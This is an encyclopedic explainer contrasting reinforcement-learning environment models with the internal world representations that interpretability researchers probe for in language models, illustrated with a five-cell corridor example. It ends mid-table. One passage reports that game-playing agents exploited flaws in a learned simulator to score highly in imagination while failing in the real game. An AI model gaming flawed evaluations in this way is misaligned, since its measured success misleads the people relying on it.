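# World models in language models: internal concepts and beliefs, and how they differ from the environment models of reinforcement learning

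## What are the two things called a world model?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of some part of the world, but researchers use the term for two different things. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to act, a world model is a component that predicts what an environment will do after a given action. Engineers usually build it on purpose. In interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of trained neural networks, a world model is what a network has learned to represent about the world: its concepts, its record of the situation a text describes, and the claims it treats as true. Engineers don't build this second kind directly, and researchers need experiments to find it. A system can have both kinds, only one, or neither.

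### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A good model gives "Paris" most of the probability after "The capital of France is". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. To generate text, a program picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it, and runs the network again. Developers make chatbots by training such a model further on conversations and tasks.

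A language model processes its input through many layers to produce a prediction. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. Weights stay fixed after training but activations differ from text to text, so any information the network has about the current text must be in its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that several layers may therefore read and write the same information, so an experimenter who wants to change it may have to edit more than one layer.

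The training target contains only tokens, with no separate entries for cities, people or the positions of chess pieces. If a trained model's activations carry information about such things, it is because the information was in the text or because the model learned to represent it as training improved its predictions.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a car on a track. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and learning means finding a policy that collects a large total reward over time.

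Often the agent cannot observe the full state. A driving agent may receive only a camera image, which shows where the car is but not how fast it is moving. It then needs a latent state, a compressed summary of past observations from which it can predict what comes next. Control theorists use "belief state" to mean a probability distribution over the hidden states of an environment, which is different from a belief that some claim is true.

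A model-free agent learns its policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action leads to, directly from trial and error. A model-based agent also has a model of the environment, which it can use to predict the results of actions before taking them. Its designers either supply that model, as with the rules of chess, or train a separate module to learn it. Li and colleagues observe that in both cases the designers decide where the model is, and "there is no mystery involved." Model-free agents have no such module, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that some model-free navigation agents form internal maps of the spaces they move through. The interpretability question therefore arises for reinforcement-learning agents too.

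### History of the phrase

Both uses have a precursor in *The Nature of Explanation*, by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943). Craik supposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", which it can use to try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output follows the water level, though the machine looks nothing like a tide. Craik's proposal joined two ideas that were later separated: that an inner structure corresponds to an outer one, and that an organism runs this inner structure to choose among actions.

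Early AI research used the phrase "world model" in a different sense from present-day reinforcement learning. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver whose world model was a collection of logical formulas stating which objects were where. The effects of actions were not part of the world model, but were described by separate operators that turned one world model into another. This is closer to the interpretability sense, except that people wrote the formulas by hand. Handcrafted models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model", as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts.

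Meanwhile researchers had begun to let neural networks learn the model. In 1990 Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, paired a control network, which chose actions, with a "model network". The model network learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" units that reported the reward. It had to predict the ordinary inputs as well as the pain so that training could trace a later pain back through the environment to the action that caused it. At a conference the same year, Thrun, Moller and Linden presented *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*. Their network predicted the next state and reward from an action, and they chained copies of it together to look several steps ahead. They described work by Munro, Jordan and Barto from 1987 to 1989 as already combining an "adaptive world model" with a controller, so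 the phrase "world model" can't be credited to any one author. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

Much later, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the term popular in deep learning. It describes an agent for a car-racing game, built from three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network predicted the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and its own record of the past. A small controller chose the actions. The vision and memory networks together made up the world model and had about 4.8 million parameters. The controller had 867, and only the controller had access to the reward.

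Li and colleagues trace the interpretability use of the term partly to neuroscience, where experimenters found cells in rats' brains whose activity corresponds to the animal's location. These experimenters had looked for a function from neural activity to some aspect of the world, and researchers later looked for the same kind of function in artificial networks. For example, a 2022 study of a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello found a function from the network's activations to the state of the board. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately "is learning a world model". Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject this claim.

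### The two senses defined

*Predictive environment model* is a convenient name for the reinforcement-learning sense. It is a model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give the narrow definition as two learned functions:

- T(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′, given the current state s and the action a;
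- R(r | s, a), the probability of each reward r, given the same state and action.

Some examples, such as the racing agent, lack the second function. The action is harder to leave out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, not just which observations tend to occur together.

An *epistemic world model* is what a network internally represents about the world, whether or not it can simulate actions. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the network can use. "Epistemic" is a descriptive label, not an established term, and interpretability researchers mostly write "world model" or "world representation" without a qualifier. The label doesn't imply knowledge in the strict sense, since a network can represent things that are false. Li and colleagues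 use a definition of this kind. They explicitly drop the requirement that a world model simulate the results of actions, and require only that the network represent the current state of the world in a nontrivial way. They spend most of their paper explaining what "nontrivial" means.

Mitchell illustrates the difference with a spectrum taken from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. An epistemic world model may be no more than a map, but a predictive environment model has to do more than an orrery, because an orrery runs through one fixed sequence and offers no choice of action.

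Evidence for an epistemic world model comes mainly from probes and interventions. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. An intervention is an edit to those activations to test whether the output changes to match the edited content.

| | Predictive environment model | Epistemic world model |
|---|---|---|
| What it models | How an environment changes from step to step | Concepts, situations and claims about the world |
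| What goes in | A state, or a summary of past observations, and an action | The network's ordinary input; for a language model, text |
| What comes out | The next state or observation, often a reward | No output of its own; a pattern of activations that later layers can use |
| Who put it there | Designers, who write it or train a module for the purpose | Nobody deliberately; it forms while the network learns some other task |
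| Are actions required? | Yes | No |
| How researchers judge success | Accuracy of the predictions, and how well an agent performs with them | Whether a probe can read the content, and whether an intervention on it changes the output as expected |

The rows differ so much that an answer about one sense settles little about the other. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that the network Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model does not necessarily contain a world model by the interpretability definition. It is designed to predict the next frame, but one would have to use probes, as with any other network, to find out whether it does so through a readable representation of the track and the car.

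### Video generators and simulators made of text

Two newer kinds of system are also called world models. The first is the video generator. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) contrasts two uses of the term. The chip maker NVIDIA uses it for models that learn an environment's dynamics and generate videos of it, while some researchers reserve it for generators that respond to actions. Here too, the distinction depends on actions. Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, is a predictive environment model whose states are images. A system that only turns a written prompt into a clip predicts how a scene might unfold, but it can't predict what a different action would have led to, so it only partly fits the reinforcement-learning sense. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), however, count one-step prediction without actions as the lowest of three levels of world modelling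 in *Agentic World Modeling*, and require sensitivity to interventions only from the second level up. They also note that a vision researcher may grade a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher grades it by whether an agent does better with it, so results reported under the same name are often impossible to compare.

The second kind is a language model that simulates an environment for another agent. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reviews work in which both states and actions are text. A program might give the language model a description of a web page and a proposed click, and the model would write out the resulting page. In that role it is a predictive environment model, regardless of how it works internally. The same network's epistemic world model concerns what its activations represent about web pages, which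 is a separate question.

### A corridor with five cells

A toy example can illustrate the difference between the two senses. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and a walker starts in cell 2. The move L lowers the walker's cell number by one, and R raises it by one. Each end of the corridor has a wall, and a move into a wall leaves the walker in place.

One system, the step predictor, takes a cell and a move and outputs the next cell. Given cell 3 and R, it outputs 4, and given cell 4 and R, it outputs 4 again. With five cells and two moves, there are only ten cases, so a programmer could write them all down. The step predictor is itself a world model in the predictive sense, so the open question is whether its ten answers are right. It does not keep track of the walker, so someone has to supply the current cell each time.

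The other system, the string reader, reads a string of moves and answers, yes or no, whether one more R would hit the wall. It never receives a cell number. Its training data contained only strings and correct answers.

| String | Cells, from the start | Would a further R hit the wall? |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| RRRL | 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 | No |
| LRRR | 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| LLRR | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | No |

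The right answer is "yes" exactly when the walker stands in cell 4, so the string reader could succeed by keeping an internal record of the cell and updating it with each letter. It could also answer many strings correctly without one. The rule "yes if the string ends in RR" is correct for three of the four strings and fails on LLRR. Another rule starts from 2, adds one for every R, subtracts one for every L and answers "yes" if the total is 4. Of the four strings, it fails only on RRRL, because it counts the third R even though the wall blocked that move, so its total is 4 when the walker is in cell 3. A memorised list of 2,047 entries would give the correct answer for every string of up to ten moves.

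For the string reader, "having a world model" means that its activations distinguish the five cells and its answers depend on that distinction. It reads L and R as text rather than choosing them as actions, and it outputs only a yes or no to one fixed question. So even if it tracks the walker perfectly, nobody can use it directly to look up where L leads from cell 3.

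## How does a reinforcement-learning agent use a world model?

An agent that can look up where L leads from cell 3 can compare plans before it moves. It uses the two functions of a predictive environment model: the transition model, P(s′ | s, a), and the reward model, simplified here to the expected reward, R(s, a). To test a plan, the agent gives the transition model the current state and the plan's first action, then the predicted state and the second action, and so on to the end of the plan, adding up the predicted rewards along the way. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout.

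### Plans in the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, let the walker receive a reward of 1 on entering cell 4, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. A discount factor γ of 0.9 makes delayed rewards count for less. A plan that brings rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

From cell 2, the model gives these rollouts:

| Plan | Predicted cells | Predicted rewards | Value |
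|---|---|---|---|
| R R | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 0.9 |
| L R R R | 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| L L R R | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The planner chooses R R without taking a step in the real corridor. If the reward moved to cell 0, the planner could keep its transition model, change only the reward model, and calculate that L L is now worth 0.9.

Checking every plan becomes impractical as plans get longer. With two choices per move, there are 16 four-move plans but more than a million twenty-move plans. Practical planners therefore search selectively or plan only a few moves ahead. In model predictive control, which Zhu (2026) describes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the agent plans over a short horizon, executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Each new observation replaces a prediction, so errors have less time to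 build up.

The agent could also act optimally without a world model. The policy "always go right" is optimal from every cell, because the reward lies at the right-hand end and every L delays it. Following this policy requires no transition model or reward model, or even the number of the current cell. A model-free agent can find it by trying both moves in each cell and keeping an estimate of the discounted reward that follows each one. Once it has learned, its estimates for cell 2 are 0.9 for R and 0.729 for L. The planner computes the same numbers, but the model-free agent has no record that L leads from cell 2 to cell 1. Perfect behaviour in the corridor is therefore no evidence of a predictive environment model. The two agents behave differently only when something changes. If the reward moves to cell 0, the model-free agent has to learn its estimates again from new steps, many of them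 in the wrong direction.

### Dyna

Richard Sutton's Dyna, in the form he published in 1991, combines model-free and model-based learning. After each real step, the agent adjusts its value estimates, as a model-free agent would, and corrects its model using the next state and reward it observed. Between real steps, it uses the model to generate imagined steps and applies the same value update to them.

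Suppose a Dyna agent has tried every move in the corridor and has just entered cell 4 for the first time. Its estimate for R in cell 3 rises to 1, and its other estimates are still 0. A simple model-free agent, which updates only the step it has just taken, must walk from cell 2 to cell 3 again before its estimate for R in cell 2 can rise. The Dyna agent can imagine that step. Its model predicts cell 3 and no reward, so the estimate for R in cell 2 becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Another imagined step, from cell 1, gives 0.81. The main practical reason for having a model is that it can replace real experience in this way.

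Dyna is now used mostly as a template for larger systems. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes the Dreamer agents, discussed below, as Dyna applied to images. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) point out in *What model does MuZero learn?* that Dreamer computes its policy from imagined steps alone, whereas Dyna mixes them with real ones. Roboticists use the idea too. Zhu reports recent work that improves pretrained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a learned model, which reduces the number of costly trials on real machines.

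### Ha and Schmidhuber's agents

The 2018 racing agent, with its vision, memory and controller parts, had a world model but did not plan with it. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving. They used the recorded frames to train the vision network to compress each frame into a code, z, from which a decoder could reconstruct it. They then trained the memory network, which keeps its record of the past in a hidden state, h, to predict the next code. Its prediction was a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, since more than one thing might happen next. The controller was a single linear function of z and h. An evolutionary algorithm tuned its weights by trying out variants and favouring those that scored well.

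When the controller received only z, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, and its average score over 100 trials was 632. Adding h, the memory network's hidden state, raised the average to 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task. The hidden state already carried information about what was likely to come next, and the controller used this information without simulating future steps.

A second experiment did use the model as a simulator. In a task from the shooting game Doom, the agent had to dodge fireballs and scored one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counted as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the memory network to also predict whether the agent would die in the next frame, so that the network could stand in for the whole game. They then trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions, which they called a dream, and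 moved it to the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 steps.

Some early controllers exploited flaws in the model by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. To prevent this, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's "temperature", which made its sampled predictions more random.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
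|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect inside the model but slightly worse in the game than random play, which averaged 210. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, explains that such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network." The same effect can occur in the corridor if a learned step predictor gets nine of its ten predictions right but wrongly predicts that L from cell 0 leads to cell 4. From cell 1, a planner then chooses L L, with a predicted value of 0.9, over R R R, with 0.81. It walks to cell 0 and keeps bumping into the left wall. From cell 2, it still picks R R and does perfectly.

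Researchers now treat this design largely as a teaching example. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that its parts are trained in separate stages and that its vision network encodes each frame without information from earlier ones. In the Dreamer agents, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), vision and memory are combined in a single model and trained together.

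### Dreamer

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present the third version of Dreamer. Its latent state at time t consists of a memory, h_t, and a code for the current observation, z_t. Three functions do the main work:

- h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) updates the memory from the previous latent state and action;
- z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) encodes the current observation x_t in the light of that memory;
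- ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t) guesses the code without the observation.

Other networks use h_t and z_t to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation. When the agent imagines a future, it has no observation to encode, so it uses the guess ẑ_t in place of z_t.

Hafner and colleagues train all these networks together to minimise

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

averaged over sampled codes and summed over time steps. The prediction loss, L_pred, penalises errors in the reconstructed observation, the reward and the continuation signal. L_dyn and L_rep both measure how far the guess's distribution is from the encoder's, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. L_dyn moves the guess towards the code. L_rep, with its smaller weight, moves the code towards the guess, which makes the codes more predictable. With those two losses alone, the encoder could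 output the same code for every frame, and the guess would always be right and always useless. The reconstruction term prevents this. As a further safeguard, Hafner and colleagues switch L_dyn and L_rep off whenever the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

Dreamer trains its policy on trajectories predicted by its world model. Starting from latent states that come from recorded experience, an "actor" network picks actions and the model predicts their consequences over 16 steps. A "critic" network estimates the rewards beyond those steps. In the real environment, the actor picks each action directly from the latent state, without lookahead, so Dreamer needs the predicted trajectories only to train the policy. With one fixed configuration, it outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft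 from scratch, without human data.

Imagination in latent space has since become the standard approach in model-based reinforcement learning, according to *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later revisions, lists a fourth Dreamer from 2025 that also trains its policy on imagined trajectories. Much current work changes one component at a time:

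- **The memory.** *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with DreamerV3's recurrent network, with a transformer version called TWISTER, and with R2I, which uses a state-space model, another kind of sequence network.
- **The imagined futures.** Dreamer samples a single latent state at each imagined step. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* keeps several competing hypotheses instead, and reports a 4.5 percent higher score and 28 percent lower variance in a simulated game of tag.
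- **The reconstruction.** *MuDreamer* (2024) observes that a pixel-reconstruction loss forces all information about the observations through the hidden state. Dreamer-CDP predicts representations instead of pixels. R2-Dreamer, which *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes, matches the latent state to the encoder's own output for the current observation.

### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, went further and built an agent whose model never predicts an observation. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the real rules of the game, whereas MuZero had to learn a substitute. It has three functions:

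- a representation function turns past observations into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t);
- a dynamics function takes a hidden state and a proposed action and gives a reward and the next hidden state, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k−1}, a^k);
- a prediction function reads a policy and a value from any hidden state, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).

The superscript k counts imagined steps. To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible action sequences from s⁰. The search favours actions that have a high estimated value, have a high probability under the policy, or have seldom been tried in the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The share of visits each first action receives is usually a better policy than the network's own, so MuZero trains the network's policy to match it.

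In training, MuZero's model runs five steps along a recorded sequence of actions. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the observed reward, the predicted policy with the search's policy, and the predicted value with later rewards or the final result of the game. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with a board or a picture. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it." In 2019 MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games. Zhu still uses it in 2026 as the example of tree search with a learned latent model, and describes other designs that also learn rewards or values instead of reconstructing observations in full.

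### Value equivalence

It may seem odd that one can plan with a model that predicts no observations. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it can work. Planning often relies on the Bellman operator, which takes a function v that scores states and looks one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is the action that policy π picks in state s, and S′ is the next state. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if both models yield the same T_π v for every policy π and function v in those sets. The models may predict different next states, as long as the reward plus the discounted average score is the same.

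Suppose the corridor's walls are all painted either red or blue, with equal probability, at the start of each episode, and the agent observes its cell and the colour. The environment now has ten states instead of five, but the colour doesn't affect the moves or the rewards. A MuZero-style model can map "cell 3, red" and "cell 3, blue" to the same latent state. From that state it predicts a reward of 1 for R, a value of 1 and the policy "go right", all correct for both colours. The same holds in every other cell, so the model can plan perfectly with a latent state that contains no information about the colour.

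Training a Dreamer-style model with a decoder favours keeping the colour in the latent state. If the latent state lacks it, the decoder can do no better than give each colour a probability of one half, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the loss on every frame. The model can remove that extra loss by storing one bit.

A value-equivalent model can omit the colour but does not have to. The colour is part of the input, and MuZero's loss has no term that penalises keeping it in the latent state. Two training runs could therefore both reach perfect predictions even if only one kept the colour.

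How much a model may omit also depends on which policies and functions it has to evaluate. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions either shrinks the set of value-equivalent models or leaves it unchanged. In the unpainted corridor, with the rewards known, a model that gives the right results for two policies ("always L" and "always R") and five linearly independent functions must have every transition probability right.

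MuZero does not get near that limit. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the learned models' predicted discounted rewards with the true ones. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and the errors grew as the evaluated policy departed from the one that had collected the data. MuZero still benefits from planning, because its search favors actions to which its policy assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. The researchers speculate that the model may help mostly by giving the value and policy functions a richer representation, and only to a limited extent by finding better plans.

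### Joint-embedding prediction

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, uses neither reconstruction nor reward. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent vector z_t and a later observation into z_{t+1}. A predictor learns to output z_{t+1} from z_t and, in some versions, an action. The model predicts only what the encoder keeps, so it need not account for every pixel.

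Training can fail because the encoder helps to set its own target. Zhu explains that an encoder that maps everything to the same constant makes prediction perfect but the result worthless. LeWorldModel, a recent design that Zhu describes, counters this by pushing the latent vectors towards a spread-out, bell-shaped distribution while it learns to predict the effects of actions. Zhu also warns of a subtler failure, in which an encoder keeps what is easy to predict and discards what matters for control. An extreme case in the painted corridor is an encoder that outputs only the wall colour. Its vectors differ between episodes, but the colour never changes within an episode, so the next vector is perfectly predictable even though it contains nothing about where the walker is.

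An agent can plan with an action-conditioned JEPA by encoding a picture of the goal and searching for actions whose predicted final latent vector is closest to the goal's. With the colour-only encoder, every plan's final vector would be equally far from the goal's, so the planner would have no basis for choosing one.

V-JEPA learns from video without action labels, so it is not a full predictive environment model on its own. Zidan and colleagues list its successor, V-JEPA 2, among the pretrained models that have been useful for robot planning. They also cite the founding of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) as a sign of growing investment in world models.

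### Prediction as a training aid

Some recent agents learn to predict the results of their actions but never use those predictions when they act. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* adds a second loss to the reinforcement learning of a language model, which trains the model to predict the text that the environment returns. After training, the model only picks actions. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the extra loss raised average success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 70.0 to 77.9 percent with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 87.6 to 90.4 percent with another. Zhu reports a similar result from robotics. A system called Fast-WAM learns to predict future video frames together with actions. It skips the frames at run time but stays competitive with systems that generate both. It is hard to say that such agents "use" a world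 model, even though learning to predict has improved their policies.

### How researchers judge these models

Researchers mainly use three measures: prediction error, return and sample efficiency.

Prediction error compares the model's output with what happened, whether that output is a frame, a reward or a value. A low average error can hide important errors. The faulty step predictor gives nine correct answers out of ten, but it makes a planner fail in cell 1 and does no harm in cell 2. Zhu argues more generally that errors in states the policy visits may matter more than larger errors elsewhere, and that a model can predict observations accurately while missing what matters most for choosing an action.

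Return is the total reward the agent collects. It depends on the policy as well as the model, so an agent can earn a high return even if its model contributes little. Where moving right is always best, the policy "always go right" earns the highest possible return with no model. In Atari, MuZero still performed well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation, which left the choice of move to the policy network. An agent can also earn a high return with a model that makes obvious mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model could not keep track of the exact number of monsters, yet the controller trained inside it beat the best score on the public leaderboard.

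Sample efficiency is the amount of real experience an agent needs to reach a given score. After 200 million Atari frames, a version of MuZero designed to reuse old data reached a median of 731 percent of the human score, while the best model-free agent in the comparison reached 431 percent. This is evidence that the whole method learns more from each frame, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from accurate rollouts, from the richer representation that He and colleagues suspect, or from reusing data.

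None of the three measures shows what the latent state represents. Two MuZero-style agents in the painted corridor can have the same errors in reward and value, earn the same return and learn equally fast, even if only one has the wall colour in its latent state. A decoder gives somewhat more information, because if it always paints the walls the right colour, the latent state must carry the colour in some form. But an accurate picture doesn't show which part of the latent state carries the colour or whether the policy depends on it. Zhu also notes that a learned latent state need not correspond one to one with the environment's own state. Researchers therefore have to examine the activations directly, and some have done so by training probes on environment models.

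## When does a network contain a world model nobody gave it?

A researcher can test whether an agent in the painted corridor keeps the wall colour in its latent state by training a probe to predict red or blue from that state. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) applies this method to predictive environment models, with a separate probe for each coordinate of the simulator's true state. But a successful probe is weak evidence of a world model, because the probe may have computed the answer itself, or the answer may already have been easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues wrote their definition to exclude such trivial cases.

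### The definition

Li and colleagues describe a network as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. The inputs come from a world, W, through an observation function, α, such as a camera. They split the network into two parts. The first part, f₁, turns the input into an internal state, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into the output. Z contains a world model, M, if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that for every state w of the world

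g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

On the left, we observe the world, run the first part of the network and read M from the activations. On the right, we take M directly from the world. The network contains the model if both give the same result.

The table applies the symbols to the string reader in the five-cell corridor and to Li and colleagues' example, a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons matched the best methods of the time at predicting whether a review was positive or negative.

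| Symbol | String reader | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | The walker in the corridor | The reviewers and their feelings |
| α, the observation function | Writing down each move as L or R | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X, the input | A string of moves | The text of a review |
| Z, the internal state | Activations after the last letter | Activations of the neurons |
| Y, the output | Yes or no | The next character |
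| M, the world model | The current cell, 0 to 4 | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁, from W to M | Looking up where the walker is | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g, from Z to M | A linear function | The value of one neuron |

Both φ₁ and g have to be simple. Otherwise the definition would cover everything, because one could choose any function g, call its output M, and say that the network had a model of M. For g, "simple" usually means linear. For φ₁, it often means only that a person can understand the function, since nobody can describe mathematically how Amazon reviews are produced. Some researchers make linearity part of the definition. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) defines a spatial world model as a linear representation of physical space and the arrangement of objects in it.

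Li and colleagues don't expect the equation to hold exactly in practice. A network may use both a world model and shortcuts, so the world model may explain only part of the network's behaviour.

### How researchers fit a probe

To find g, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the true M, and record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last letter of the string. They leave the network's weights unchanged. A linear probe for a number has the form

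m̂ = w·z + b

where z is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Ordinary least squares chooses the w and b that minimise the sum of (m − m̂)² over the training examples. A transformer layer has thousands of activations, so the probe can easily fit accidents of the training set. Ridge regression reduces this risk by adding a penalty, λ‖w‖², for large weights. If M is a category, the probe gives each category a linear score and converts the scores into probabilities.

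Researchers then test the probe on inputs it did not train on. They often report R², the share of the variance in the true values that the probe explains. Testing on new inputs helps detect memorisation. Suppose the string reader has only memorised a list of strings, with a separate neuron that switches on for each one. A linear probe trained on the whole list can read the cell perfectly by giving each neuron the right cell number as its weight. It fails on strings left out of its training because it never learned the weights for their neurons.

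Difference-in-means is an even simpler method. A researcher finds a direction for "cell 4 rather than cell 3" by averaging the activations for strings that end in cell 4 and subtracting the average for strings that end in cell 3. A new activation's position along that direction then indicates which of the two cells its string ends in.

The direction picks up everything that differs between the two groups. In the corridor, every string that ends in cell 4 has R as its last letter, and the only four-move string that ends in cell 3 is RRRL. If the researcher uses only four-move strings, the direction might just mark the last letter. Adding strings such as LRR, which reaches cell 3 with R as its last letter, helps to separate the cell from the last letter.

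The same problem arises with real models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes a "pain direction" that Tagliabue and colleagues found in 25 language models. They subtracted the average for control sentences from the average for sentences about pain. The resulting direction seemed almost unrelated to the fear direction (cosine 0.12) because the controls included sentences about fear, and subtracting them removed much of what pain and fear share. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured both directions against a neutral baseline, the cosine was 0.58.

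### Control tasks

Andreas (2024) explains in *Language Models as World Models* why the probe should be simple. A deep network used as a probe might itself learn to work out the situation from the text. If the string reader's activations only copied the letters, a powerful enough probe could learn to add up the moves and allow for the walls, so its success would not be evidence that the string reader does so.

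Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

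| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to tell apart.

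Later researchers found weaknesses in the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup with no learned parameters is optimal for the control task. The lookup returns the tag that the word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

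High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe just memorised a label for each word, but it doesn't show that the network worked out the property, which might already have been easy to read from the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property." That is too strong if it means that the network worked the property out.

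### When the input already contains the model

Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* if no function as simple as g can read it directly from the input X. For example, if g is linear, the world model counts as learned if no linear function of X can read it.

The string reader's cell passes this test. Write R as 1 and L as −1, so that a linear function of the input multiplies each letter by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Changing the first letter from L to R must then always change the total by the same amount, whatever letters follow. In the corridor, it doesn't:

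| Remaining letters | With L first | With R first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | LRRR ends in cell 4 | RRRR ends in cell 4 | 0 |
| LRL | LLRL ends in cell 0 | RLRL ends in cell 2 | 2 |

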